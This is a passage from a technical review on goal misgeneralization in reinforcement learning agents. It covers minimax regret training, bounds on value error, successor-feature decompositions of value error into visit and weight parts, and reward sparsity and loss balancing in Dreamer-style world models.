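If training data leave a goal ambiguous, a designer can add levels that distinguish the possible goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such levels an agent needs and how to find them automatically. In one of their games, a mouse must reach cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. A level with the cheese elsewhere distinguishes the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner,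 because going to the corner is no longer a good way to get the cheese.

Ordinary training optimizes average return, so rare levels have little influence. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the policy's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it may stop at this policy when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

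The alternative is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. This shortfall is its regret on a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(\theta) - V^{\pi}(\theta)$$

Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, however rare such levels are. Abdel Sadek and his co-authors prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

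In their experiments, agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned the right goal only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the three games, and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method they tried succeeded with 1%. Their strongest method stored high-regret levels, made edited copies of them, and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

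Designers usually can't calculate the best possible return, so practical methods estimate it from the best return the agent has achieved so far. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than random sampling in a game about collecting keys to open chests. The estimates of regret were unreliable because high returns were hard to reach by chance in the distinguishing levels, where chests were scarce. If the original supply contained no distinguishing levels, the method could work only by creating some through its edits.

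Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward signal is reliable in the distinguishing levels. It is reliable in the cheese game because someone has already decided that cheese earns a reward wherever it lies. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, no one could calculate the agent's regret until the designer had decided which object should earn the reward.

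## Separating knowledge from objective in a value error

A value head can be wrong for reasons unrelated to reward. Take the coin 40 steps away, which is worth about 8.87 to an agent that runs straight to it. That value falls to about 4.43 if the coin's reward halves, if a wider gap makes half of all jumps fail, or if the agent stops at the edge half the time, with everything else unchanged. A value head that still outputs 8.87 is off by the same amount in all three cases, but only the first error comes from failing to reflect a change in reward.

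Value errors also spread across states. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) is a review of how agents and brains store predictions. They note that a local change, such as a blocked route, usually changes a dynamics model only locally but changes stored values in many places. If a pit opens just in front of the coin, the dynamics model is wrong about one jump, while the value head is wrong about every state on the way to it. A researcher who counted wrong predictions state by state would find one error in the dynamics model and dozens in the value head, all caused by the same pit.

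### How much each part can contribute

A standard result bounds the error that the reward head and the dynamics model can cause. Fix a policy, and let $\hat V$ be the value it would have if the agent's reward head and dynamics model were exactly right. Let $e_r$ be the reward head's largest error in any situation. Let $e_p$ be the dynamics model's largest total-variation error, meaning the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states. Rewards are never negative, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value.

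The Bellman equation holds for both $V$ and $\hat V$. Subtracting one from the other gives, for each state,

$$V - \hat V = (r - \hat r) + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V]\right) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V - \hat V]$$

The first part is at most $e_r$. The second is at most $\gamma e_p V_{\max}$, because moving a share $e_p$ of the probability from the worst next state to the best one changes the average by at most $e_p V_{\max}$. The third is at most $\gamma$ times the largest value error anywhere. If $D$ is that largest error, then $D \le e_r + \gamma e_p V_{\max} + \gamma D$, and so

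$$D \le \frac{e_r + \gamma\, e_p V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward and dynamics errors are both 0.01. Then $V_{\max}$ is 100. The reward error can contribute up to 1 to the value error, and the dynamics error up to 99.

This is a worst case, and at these numbers the bound excludes nothing, since values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100. But large effects do occur. If a room gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its value is 100. A dynamics model that wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of leaving for a place with no reward would put that value at about 50, whereas a reward head that is off by 0.01 at every step would shift it by only 1.

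Other dynamics errors, like the misplaced background clouds in a value-equivalent model, do no harm. Total variation can also overstate how much an error matters. If a model puts the character one pixel to the left of where it certainly lands, its total-variation error is 1, the maximum, although the value may barely change. So equal numbers for $e_r$ and $e_p$ don't mean that the reward head and the dynamics model are equally good. The bound does establish that a value estimate can be badly wrong even when the reward head is excellent and the dynamics model's errors are small.

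### Simple games with complicated values

A value head might also fail because its task is harder than the dynamics model's. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves that an environment with simple rules can have a very complicated optimal value function.

Their first example amounts to a game with a row of $n$ lamps. Each move flips two lamps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when every lamp is off. The reward is easy to compute because it only requires checking that no lamp is lit, and the next state is easy because only two lamps change. The optimal value, however, depends on whether the number of lit lamps is even or odd, which no move can change. It is positive if the number is even and zero if it is odd, so changing any single lamp switches it between the two.

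Zhu and her co-authors measured a function's complexity by the size of the logic circuit needed to compute it, with the circuit's depth (its longest chain of operations) fixed as $n$ grows. Under this limit, the reward and the dynamics can be computed by circuits whose size grows only polynomially with $n$, but an older theorem about odd and even counts implies that the optimal value cannot. They extended the result to a broader family of games, in which a counter points to one lamp at a time and the agent decides whether to flip it. The result holds in these games for any target pattern of lamps.

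They also trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to predict the next state, the reward and the optimal value for five simulated bodies, including a hopper and a walker. The value error was by far the largest for all five. This is weaker evidence than the theorems, partly because the "optimal" values were a trained agent's estimates. The error measure also divides each squared error by the average square of the quantity being predicted. This probably makes next-state prediction look better, because a body's next position is close to its present one and a network that copied its input would already score well. The data also came from the trained agent's own trajectories, so none of it was off distribution.

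*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) argues that the gap Zhu and colleagues proved may not be very significant, and constructs games with a wider one. In some of these games, the rules are simple, but representing either the optimal policy or the optimal value is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. In others, the rules and the optimal policy are simple, and only the optimal value is hard to represent. An agent can therefore know exactly what to do without being able to estimate accurately how well it will do.

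These results make a failed value head weaker evidence that objectives generalize badly. In the lamp game, a limited value head would struggle whether the reward was for turning every lamp off or for some other pattern, so its failure would be about as probable if objectives generalized well as if they generalized badly. The results don't show that this situation is typical, though. They concern the optimal value, while most critics estimate the value of the agent's current policy. They also concern what a network can represent, and a network may generalize poorly even on a function it can represent. It is also easy to invent a game with complicated dynamics but a simple value function, such as one where the reward arrives at the first step and everything complicated that happens afterwards is irrelevant to it.

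### Visits and weights

A value estimate is a single number, but it can be written as a product of two things, one about what will happen and one about what is rewarded. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan. For a fixed policy, let $M(s,s')$ be the expected number of visits to state $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up gives the value:

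$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, r(s')$$

Dayan called $M$ the successor representation. If $P^\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, then

$$M = I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The reward appears nowhere in $M$.

A table with a row and a column for every possible screen would be impossibly large. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the visits to states with a count of features. Suppose a short list of features $\phi$ describes what happens at each step, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi \cdot \mathbf{w}$. (The bold $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights, not the marker for the wall used earlier.) The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the expectation:

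$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \phi_t \cdot \mathbf{w}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\right] \cdot \mathbf{w} = \psi^\pi(s) \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

The vector $\psi^\pi(s)$ contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature from state $s$ onward. An agent can learn $\mathbf{w}$ by supervised learning from recorded rewards. It can learn $\psi$ the way a value head is trained, because $\psi$ satisfies a Bellman equation with $\phi$ in place of the reward.

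#### The exact split

If the agent has an estimate of each part, its value error divides exactly:

$$\hat\psi\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}} - \psi\cdot\mathbf{w} = \underbrace{(\hat\psi-\psi)\cdot\mathbf{w}}_{\text{visit error}} + \underbrace{\psi\cdot(\hat{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{w})}_{\text{weight error}} + \underbrace{(\hat\psi-\psi)\cdot(\hat{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{w})}_{\text{joint error}}$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, since everything cancels except the two products on the left.

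One example is a version of the coin game in which touching the coin earns a reward of 1 and doesn't end the episode. The two features are touching the coin and reaching the wall. In a new level with the coin halfway along, the agent's actual successor features are $\psi = (0.2, 0.9)$, so it usually misses the coin and usually reaches the wall. It predicts $\hat\psi = (0.3, 0.8)$. The true weights are $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$, because only the coin earns reward. The agent has learned $\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (0.1, 0.9)$, one of the many mixtures of coin and wall that fit the training levels perfectly.

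The true value is 0.2 and the agent's estimate is $0.03 + 0.72 = 0.75$, an error of 0.55.

| Part of the error | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visit error | $0.1 \times 1 + (-0.1) \times 0$ | 0.10 |
| Weight error | $0.2 \times (-0.9) + 0.9 \times 0.9$ | 0.63 |
| Joint error | $0.1 \times (-0.9) + (-0.1) \times 0.9$ | −0.18 |
| Total | | 0.55 |

Most of the error comes from the weights. Correcting only the weights would reduce the error to 0.10, while correcting only the predicted visits would raise it to 0.63. This is because the agent underestimates how often it reaches the wall, which partly offsets how much it overvalues the wall.

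The joint error can't be attributed to the weights or the visits alone, so assigning it to either one is arbitrary. If a researcher adds it to the weight error, the weights account for 0.45 and the visits for 0.10. If the researcher adds it to the visit error instead, the weights account for 0.63 and the visits for −0.08, so the choice changes even the sign of the visits' contribution. The weights are the main cause either way in this example, but they wouldn't always be.

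Dreamer and TD-MPC2 don't store their values as a product. A researcher could estimate $\hat\psi$ for such an agent by running its policy through its dynamics model and counting features, and fit $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ to its reward head. The value head's output might still differ from $\hat\psi\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}$. If it output 0.90 in the example, the total error would be 0.70, and the extra 0.15 would be the difference between the value head's output and the value computed from the agent's own dynamics model and reward head. One would expect such an error when the value function is too complicated for the value head.

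### What each part can relearn

Barreto and colleagues say one benefit of the product form is that "only the relevant module must be relearned" after a change. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues published an experiment with human participants that shows when this does and doesn't work. Carvalho and colleagues describe it in their review.

Participants first learned two sequences. State 1 led to state 3 and then to state 5, which paid \$10. State 2 led to state 4 and then to state 6, which paid \$1. In the next phase they saw only the last two states of each sequence. For one group, state 5 now paid \$1 and state 6 paid \$10. For the other group, the payments stayed the same, but state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Everyone then had to choose between states 1 and 2, which they hadn't seen since the first phase. State 2 was now the better choice for both groups.

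The next table gives the values that different learners would assign to the two starting states, ignoring discounting:

| Learner | Values of states 1 and 2 after payments swap | Values of states 1 and 2 after transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stores only values | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Stores visits and rewards | 1 and 10 (right) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Plans with a dynamics model | 1 and 10 (right) | 1 and 10 (right) |

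The second learner uses the successor representation. When the payments swap, it updates two rewards, and its stored visits are still correct. When the transitions swap, it still predicts that state 1 leads to state 5, because it has had no chance to start from state 1 again. Counting only states 5 and 6, its stored visits for state 1 are $\hat\psi = (1, 0)$ when the true visits are $(0, 1)$, and its reward weights of $(10, 1)$ are correct. The visit error is therefore $(1,-1)\cdot(10,1) = 9$, and the weight and joint errors are zero. The learner that stores only values has the same error of 9 for state 1 in both conditions, so we can't tell from its value error whether rewards or transitions changed.

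People did significantly better after the payments swapped than after the transitions swapped, though they coped with both to some extent. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with stored visits. But people might instead only plan, and learn about rewards faster than about transitions. To test this, the researchers ran a version in which participants chose their own path, then made a previously unrewarding state valuable. Only the rewards had changed, but a participant who had learned to avoid that state would have few stored visits to it. People did about as badly as when the transitions changed, and significantly worse than after an ordinary change of reward, which counts against the idea that they only plan.

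How well a learner handles changed transitions also depends on how it updates its estimates. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) simulated the original experiment with a learner that also tracks how its predictions vary together. When it sees state 3 lead to state 6, it changes its prediction for state 1 as well, because its predictions for states 1 and 3 have moved together before. It partly adapted to the new transitions without revisiting state 1, but it has to store a table with $n^2 \times n^2$ entries for $n$ states.

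This bears on the correction claim, that experience corrects beliefs but not goals. In a learner that stores its visits, the objective can be easier to correct than the beliefs, provided the learner keeps receiving correct rewards. Observing the new reward in state 5 once corrects the value of every state that leads there, while a changed transition can leave many predictions out of date.

### The objective's influence on the visits

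The successor features $\psi$ depend on the agent's objective as well as its knowledge, so separating them from $\mathbf{w}$ does not fully separate the two. They measure visits under a particular policy, and training selected that policy for its rewards. In the example, an agent pursuing the wall has successor features of $(0.2, 0.9)$, while an agent pursuing the coin might have $(0.95, 0.4)$ in the same level, under the same laws of motion.

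Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, made this point with two small environments that have the same transitions but different rewards for two of those transitions. The best action in the second state differs between the environments, which changes the successor features of the first state. An agent that moves from one environment to the other therefore has to relearn $\psi$ as well as $\mathbf{w}$, even though the dynamics are the same.

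The effect appeared in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach a goal cell. When the start and the goal moved by one cell at a time, keeping the old successor features helped considerably. When the goal rotated through the four corners and the agent explored afresh after every change, it averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for an agent with an ordinary value function. But when its rate of random actions stayed fixed at 30%, it learned the first goal and then hit the 200-step limit on the next, because its old successor features still described routes to the first corner.

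A researcher can avoid part of this problem by comparing $\hat\psi$ with the visits of the agent's actual policy instead of an ideal agent's, so that pursuing the wrong goal doesn't count as a visit error. But $\hat\psi$ also contains predictions about the agent's own behaviour, so if the actor freezes in front of an unfamiliar coin, the visit error can be large even with a perfect dynamics model. The policy also determines which parts of the world the comparison covers. An agent that always runs past coins is never tested on what happens after it touches one.

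Predictions about arbitrary actions depend less on the objective. In *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2019) distinguish a state description that can predict the value of one policy from one that can predict the rewards after any sequence of actions. Only the first depends on a policy. In their simplest example, an agent on a 3-by-3 grid gets a reward for entering the right-hand column, and knowing its column is enough to predict the reward for every sequence of moves. They also show that a complete set of successor tables, one for each possible first action, determines all the transition probabilities, but the table for one policy determines only the transitions which that policy produces.

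### The choice of features

The visit and weight errors have a fixed meaning only if the features do. Suppose the agent learned its own features, and they are the true ones on a different scale, so that every $\hat\psi$ is doubled and every $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is halved. Its value estimate is still 0.75 and it behaves exactly as before. But if a researcher compares its numbers with the true $\psi$ and $\mathbf{w}$ from the coin example, the result is quite different:

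| Part of the error | Original scale | Learned parts rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Visit error | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Weight error | 0.63 | 0.215 |
| Joint error | −0.18 | −0.065 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The visits now look like the main cause. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\hat\psi$ with $A\hat\psi$ and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ with $(A^{-1})^\top\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ likewise leaves $\hat\psi\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ unchanged but moves error between the terms. If the true quantities are transformed in the same way, every term stays the same. The researcher therefore has to fix the features in advance and use them to express both the agent's estimates and the true quantities.

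Holding the features fixed means deciding what counts as knowledge. Imagine an agent whose encoder represents a bare end wall as a coin, and whose weights are the correct $(1, 0)$. It runs to the wall as reliably as an agent that values walls. The split assigns all of its error to the visits and none to the objective, because it expects to touch coins that aren't there. Someone who counts the agent's idea of a coin as part of its goal would say that the goal is wrong.

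The requirement that rewards be a weighted sum of the features is easy to satisfy in principle because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, one of the features can be the reward itself. The weight is then 1 and $\psi$ is the ordinary value. The formula still holds, but it is useless for diagnosis because every error becomes a visit error. At the other extreme, a separate feature for every possible transition makes $\mathbf{w}$ the complete list of rewards. This gives the cleanest separation but is impractical in any large environment.

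Features that people can interpret fall in between, and they may not be enough to express the reward. If a coin gives reward only when the character already holds a key, no weighted sum of "touched a coin" and "holds a key" gives the right reward, so we need another feature for the combination. In general $r = \phi\cdot\mathbf{w} + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the part of the reward that the features miss. It adds a further error of up to $\max|\delta|/(1-\gamma)$ to the value. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper that starts from the same product of visits and rewards, shows that the error from using a limited set of features also depends on the environment's rewards. Its bound on this error can be smaller when only one state gives reward than when the rewards are the least favourable.

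### Forward-backward representations

Some methods learn the features and the visits together, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) compares several such methods. Zero-shot here means that the agent gets a new reward function after training and has to act well without further learning or planning.

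In a forward-backward representation, one network $F$ describes where the agent is likely to go from a state, and another network $B$ describes each state as a place to arrive. Let $\rho(s')$ be how common state $s'$ is in the training data. The method approximates the discounted visits as

$$M(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The vector $z$ stands for the task. To get it, the agent averages $B(s')\,r(s')$ over the training data. Multiplying the visits by the rewards and adding up then gives

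$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

The knowledge, $F$, and the objective, $z$, are harder to separate here than in $\psi\cdot\mathbf{w}$, despite the similar form. $F$ takes $z$ as an input because the policy depends on $z$. A mistake about the reward therefore changes both factors, because the agent predicts visits for a policy that pursues the wrong task. A mistake about the world can also change $z$, which is computed using $B$, and $B$ is learned from how states are reached. If $B$ describes a new state badly, $z$ will be wrong even when the agent has the exact reward for that state.

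The features are ambiguous here too, because multiplying $F$ by any nonzero number and dividing $B$ by it gives the same predicted visits. Di Ventura and colleagues note that training usually includes an extra loss that fixes the scale by pushing the average of $BB^\top$ toward the identity matrix. Rotating both $F$ and $B$ in the same way would still leave every prediction unchanged, so the individual entries of $z$ have no fixed meaning.

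Di Ventura and colleagues use their own division of an agent's shortfall into three parts. Reward error comes from describing the reward imperfectly, approximation error from learning state visits imperfectly, and inference error from failing to extract the best policy from what the agent has learned. They calculated each part exactly in a four-room grid with 104 states. The total was similar for all the methods, but its sources differed. A forward-backward agent has no reward error in this scheme, and its largest error was inference error. For two methods based on successor features, the reward error disappeared with enough features.

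They also explain that a shift in the rewards would appear in the approximation error or the inference error, depending on the agent, rather than in the reward error. For forward-backward agents, and for agents that use one network to predict successor features for every task, unfamiliar rewards increase the approximation error because the network has to predict state visits for policies unlike those it trained on. Another kind of agent stores successor features for a fixed set of policies and picks the action that looks best under any of them. For that agent, the shift appears as inference error because there may be no stored policy that suits the new reward. A change in what is rewarded can thus look like a failure of knowledge, so the name of the component where an error appears is not a reliable guide to its cause.

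### Changing rewards and dynamics together

Ordinary successor features assume that the dynamics stay the same. In September 2026, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, removed this assumption for environments whose transition probabilities are also a weighted sum of known features. The weights $\mathbf{p}$ describe a particular environment's dynamics, and the action-value becomes a product of three parts:

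$$Q(s,a) = \mathbf{p}^\top\, \tau(s,a)\, \mathbf{w}$$

The agent learns the matrix $\tau$, which depends on a reference policy and reference dynamics. The method only partly separates knowledge of the dynamics, because the weights $\mathbf{p}$ apply to the next transition, while predictions for later steps still follow the reference dynamics.

Nikulski and colleagues bound how much reward the agent loses by relying on old tasks. With one old task and a perfectly learned $\tau$, their bound reduces to

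$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{z}\rVert + \frac{\kappa\,\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\kappa\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the old task's reward weights, $\kappa$ limits how far the old and new transition probabilities can differ, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the reward features. A mismatch in the dynamics is divided by $1-\gamma$ once or twice more than a mismatch in the rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, each extra division multiplies the term by 100. This bound is also a worst case and follows the same pattern as the bound on value error.

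Their experiment used a 3-by-4 grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. Every step had a small cost, and the agent sometimes slipped sideways. They trained agents on a few combinations of step cost and slipperiness and tested them on a grid of 620 combinations, giving each agent the true weights it was built to use. The figures average five runs:

| What varied in training | Average error in action-values | States where the agent chose the best action |
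|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Rewards and dynamics, but the agent had no input for the dynamics | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Rewards only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The agent trained on a single step cost had the largest value error but the second-best behaviour. A wrong step cost can shift the values of all the actions in a state by similar amounts, which leaves the best action the same. The agent that had never seen the slipperiness vary had more accurate values but chose worse actions. So ranking failures by average value error can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on behaviour, even in a tiny environment. The comparison between the last two rows supports little beyond that, because step cost and slipperiness have no common scale on which their ranges could be made equally wide.

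### Use of the split for diagnosis

Nobody seems to have used the split into visit, weight and joint errors to find out why a trained agent fails in new situations. Di Ventura and colleagues come closest, but they consider reward changes under fixed dynamics and compare methods instead of diagnosing one agent's failure. Nikulski and colleagues vary both rewards and dynamics, but they supply the true reward weights at test time, so their main experiment can't show how learned weights fail.

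*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, from 2022, diagnoses value errors by reward component. When the reward is a sum of several components, its method trains a separate value function for each one. If a walking robot earned reward for speed and lost reward for falling, a designer could see that the agent's value estimate for falling was wrong, but not whether the agent had misjudged how often it would fall or how much reward it would lose per fall.

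## Differences in the amount and coverage of training data

Premise 3 requires a fair comparison between the parts, so the dynamics model must not have held up merely because it had more to learn from. In most model-based agents it does have more to learn from, though how much more depends on what one counts.

### Counting the signal

Supervision density is how much informative training signal a part of the agent receives per step of experience. Suppose an agent sees a 64-by-64 colour image at each step and learns by predicting the next one. Each step then supplies 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 pixel targets, while the reward head gets one target. If the task gives a non-zero reward once in 1,000 steps, those steps supply about 12.3 million pixel targets and a single non-zero reward.

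This count exaggerates the difference, because pixels are highly redundant. Neighbouring pixels usually match, and a model that copied the previous frame would get most of the next one right. The zeros aren't worthless either, since each one shows that a particular state earned nothing. A fairer comparison uses bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A reward that arrives at random once in 1,000 steps carries

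$$0.001\log_2\frac{1}{0.001} + 0.999\log_2\frac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.0114 \text{ bits per step}$$

or about 11 bits per 1,000 steps. Now suppose that a new frame reveals only which of 16 equally likely places the character has moved to. That is 4 bits per step and 4,000 bits per 1,000 steps, about 350 times as much as the rewards carry. The 16 places are invented, but they show how the gap can shrink from millions to hundreds and still be large.

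The value head, by contrast, has a non-zero target at every step. If the coin is 1,000 steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.997, the correct value at the start is about 0.05. But all of these targets derive from one reward. In Dreamer they also come mostly from the reward head's predictions, so if the reward head fails to predict the coin's reward, the value head has little to learn from.

### Why ignoring rewards costs so little

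Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, argue that reward heads leave sparse rewards out of their predictions because always predicting zero can give a lower error than predicting a reward at slightly the wrong time. If a reward of 1 arrives once in 1,000 steps, a head that always predicts zero makes one error of size 1, so its average squared error is 0.001. A head that predicts the reward one step too early has an average of 0.002, because it makes one error where it predicted the reward and another where it missed the real one.

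The exact step is often impossible to see. In one of their tasks a robot gets a large reward when a block first touches a bin, and the images just before and after that moment are nearly identical. Suppose the reward is equally likely to fall on any of ten steps that the head can't tell apart. It has to make the same prediction $p$ on all ten, and the total squared error is

$$9p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The total squared error is lowest at $p = 0.1$, where it equals 0.9, compared with 1 for predicting zero. This prediction is the correct average, so the predictions along a plan that passes through all ten steps add up to the correct total of 1, even though 0.1 looks like a missed reward on a graph. With absolute error, the total is $9p + (1-p) = 1 + 8p$, which is lowest at zero, so the head does best by predicting no reward at all.

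### Missed rewards in Dreamer 3

Lee and his co-authors looked for this problem in Dreamer 3 on four tasks with sparse rewards:

- a version of RoboDesk in which the robot has to push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order;
- Hand, in which a robot hand turns a block to a series of orientations;
- Earthmoving, in which a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them into a truck;
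- Crafter, the survival game with 22 achievements.

The first three also gave small rewards for progress. In RoboDesk these ranged from about 0 to 10 per step, while finishing a subtask earned 300.

The reward head missed many of the sparse rewards on all four tasks. In Crafter, it failed to predict most of the 24 sources of sparse reward that the researchers counted. The agents' behavior matched these failures. In RoboDesk, the head didn't reliably detect the end of the second subtask, and the agent got stuck after the first. In Earthmoving, the head missed the reward for dumping, and the agent often dropped its rocks beside the truck.

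Their remedy was to spread each reward over nearby steps before training on it:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_i f_i = 1$$

Uniform smoothing over nine steps turns a reward of 1 into nine rewards of 1/9. The total is unchanged, but a prediction that is a step or two early now produces only a small error. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread and a moving average that uses only past rewards were also tested.

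In Crafter, the smoothed head did better on 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached, but the scoring may have helped it. The unsmoothed head's prediction counted as correct if it exceeded half the reward at the exact step, while the smoothed head's only had to exceed half the smoothed reward. If one of ten indistinguishable steps carries a reward of 1, an unsmoothed head that sensibly predicts 0.1 on each step gets no credit.

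The returns are better evidence of a real change. Gaussian and uniform smoothing clearly raised returns on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, over three runs each. Smoothing also helped two other model-based agents on Hand, including the predecessor of TD-MPC2. It made little difference on two standard benchmarks (seven simulated-body tasks and six Atari games) where rewards were already easy to predict.

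In Crafter, however, Gaussian and uniform smoothing lowered the return even though the reward head detected more rewards. Both methods require the head to anticipate future rewards, and the researchers suspected that this made it predict rewards that never came. When they tested one-sided versions, smoothing that used only past rewards did best, while smoothing that used only future rewards did worst and produced more false alarms.

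They also tested two simpler explanations for the missed rewards. Making the reward head larger made almost no difference on RoboDesk. Choosing a sequence with a sparse reward half the time, so that the head saw many more of them, worked better than ordinary Dreamer 3 but led to slower learning than smoothing did. The missed rewards were therefore partly due to a shortage of rewarded examples, and probably also to the difficulty of predicting when rewards occur.

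All of this happened on the agents' training tasks, with no coin moved or scenery changed. A researcher who tested one of these agents only in a new situation would have found a broken reward head and could easily have blamed the new situation.

### Changing the weight on reward

Density also affects how much each prediction contributes to the loss. Dreamer's world model minimizes a weighted sum of losses for redrawing the screen, predicting the reward and predicting the next internal state. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *HarmonyDream* that the screen loss adds up errors over every pixel, while the reward loss covers one number. In the second version of Dreamer, which gave the three losses equal weight, the reward loss was about a hundredth the size of the screen loss.

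Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made the agent learn considerably faster on three simulated robot tasks. To find out why the default weight did worse on one of these tasks, pulling up a lever, Ma and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recordings. With the default weight, the model learned that the lever moves whenever the robot's arm does, so it predicted a lifted lever and the corresponding reward even when the arm had missed. Raising the reward loss weight to 100 corrected both predictions.

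The default model was wrong about both the lever and the reward, and giving reward more weight in training improved the model's knowledge of the world. The lever takes up few pixels, so an error about it adds little to the screen loss. Rare rewards can't explain these errors, because the tasks give an informative reward at every step. The weight the designer chose affected how badly each part failed, so a test of premise 1 might come out differently at another setting.

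Ma and colleagues went on to learn the weights automatically. For each loss $\mathcal{L}$ they minimize

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\sigma} + \log(1+\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ is adjusted during training. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives a rescaled loss of

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\sigma} = \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4/\mathcal{L}}}$$

A screen loss of 100 and a reward loss of 1 then become about 0.99 and 0.62. Success rates or returns on visual robot tasks rose by 10 to 69 percentage points, but the gains in Crafter were marginal. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Crafter's clean images, where the important objects are easy to see. Dreamer 3's reward head missed most of the sources of reward in Crafter, so balancing the losses better doesn't seem to fix every kind of sparsity.

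Training on reward alone doesn't work well either. When Ma and colleagues removed the screen loss, results were worse and varied widely between runs. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) also stopped the screen loss from shaping the internal state, but added the task of predicting which action the agent had just taken. They report that this added task helped particularly where rewards were extremely sparse.

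Correcting the imbalance has since become common. *EDELINE* (2025) and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) use this kind of dynamic balancing. In robotics, *WMPO* (2025) trains its reward model on equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful clips in each batch, and *WoVR* (2026) balances its training examples across 11 reward levels. Reward failures in an agent without any such correction are weak evidence that rewards are hard to learn.

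### Dynamics models and rarely visited states

A dynamics model with 12,288 targets per step can still fail in places the data never reached. The largest study of this is by Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, with the true actions and rewards, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks, following the design of Dreamer 4. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They found three kinds:

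- Perceptual: the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. Shown a new maze, the model may redraw it with the walls of a maze from training.
- Action-marginalized: the predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- Scene-diverging: a longer prediction arrives at something impossible, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Maps of four tasks showed that the model's failures were concentrated in states that were rare in the training data, especially near the edges of the region the data covered. The number of frames recorded for a task poorly predicted whether the task would suffer from ignored actions or impossible scenes, scoring 0.60 and 0.53 respectively on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Signals computed from the model's uncertainty scored between 0.87 and 0.94.

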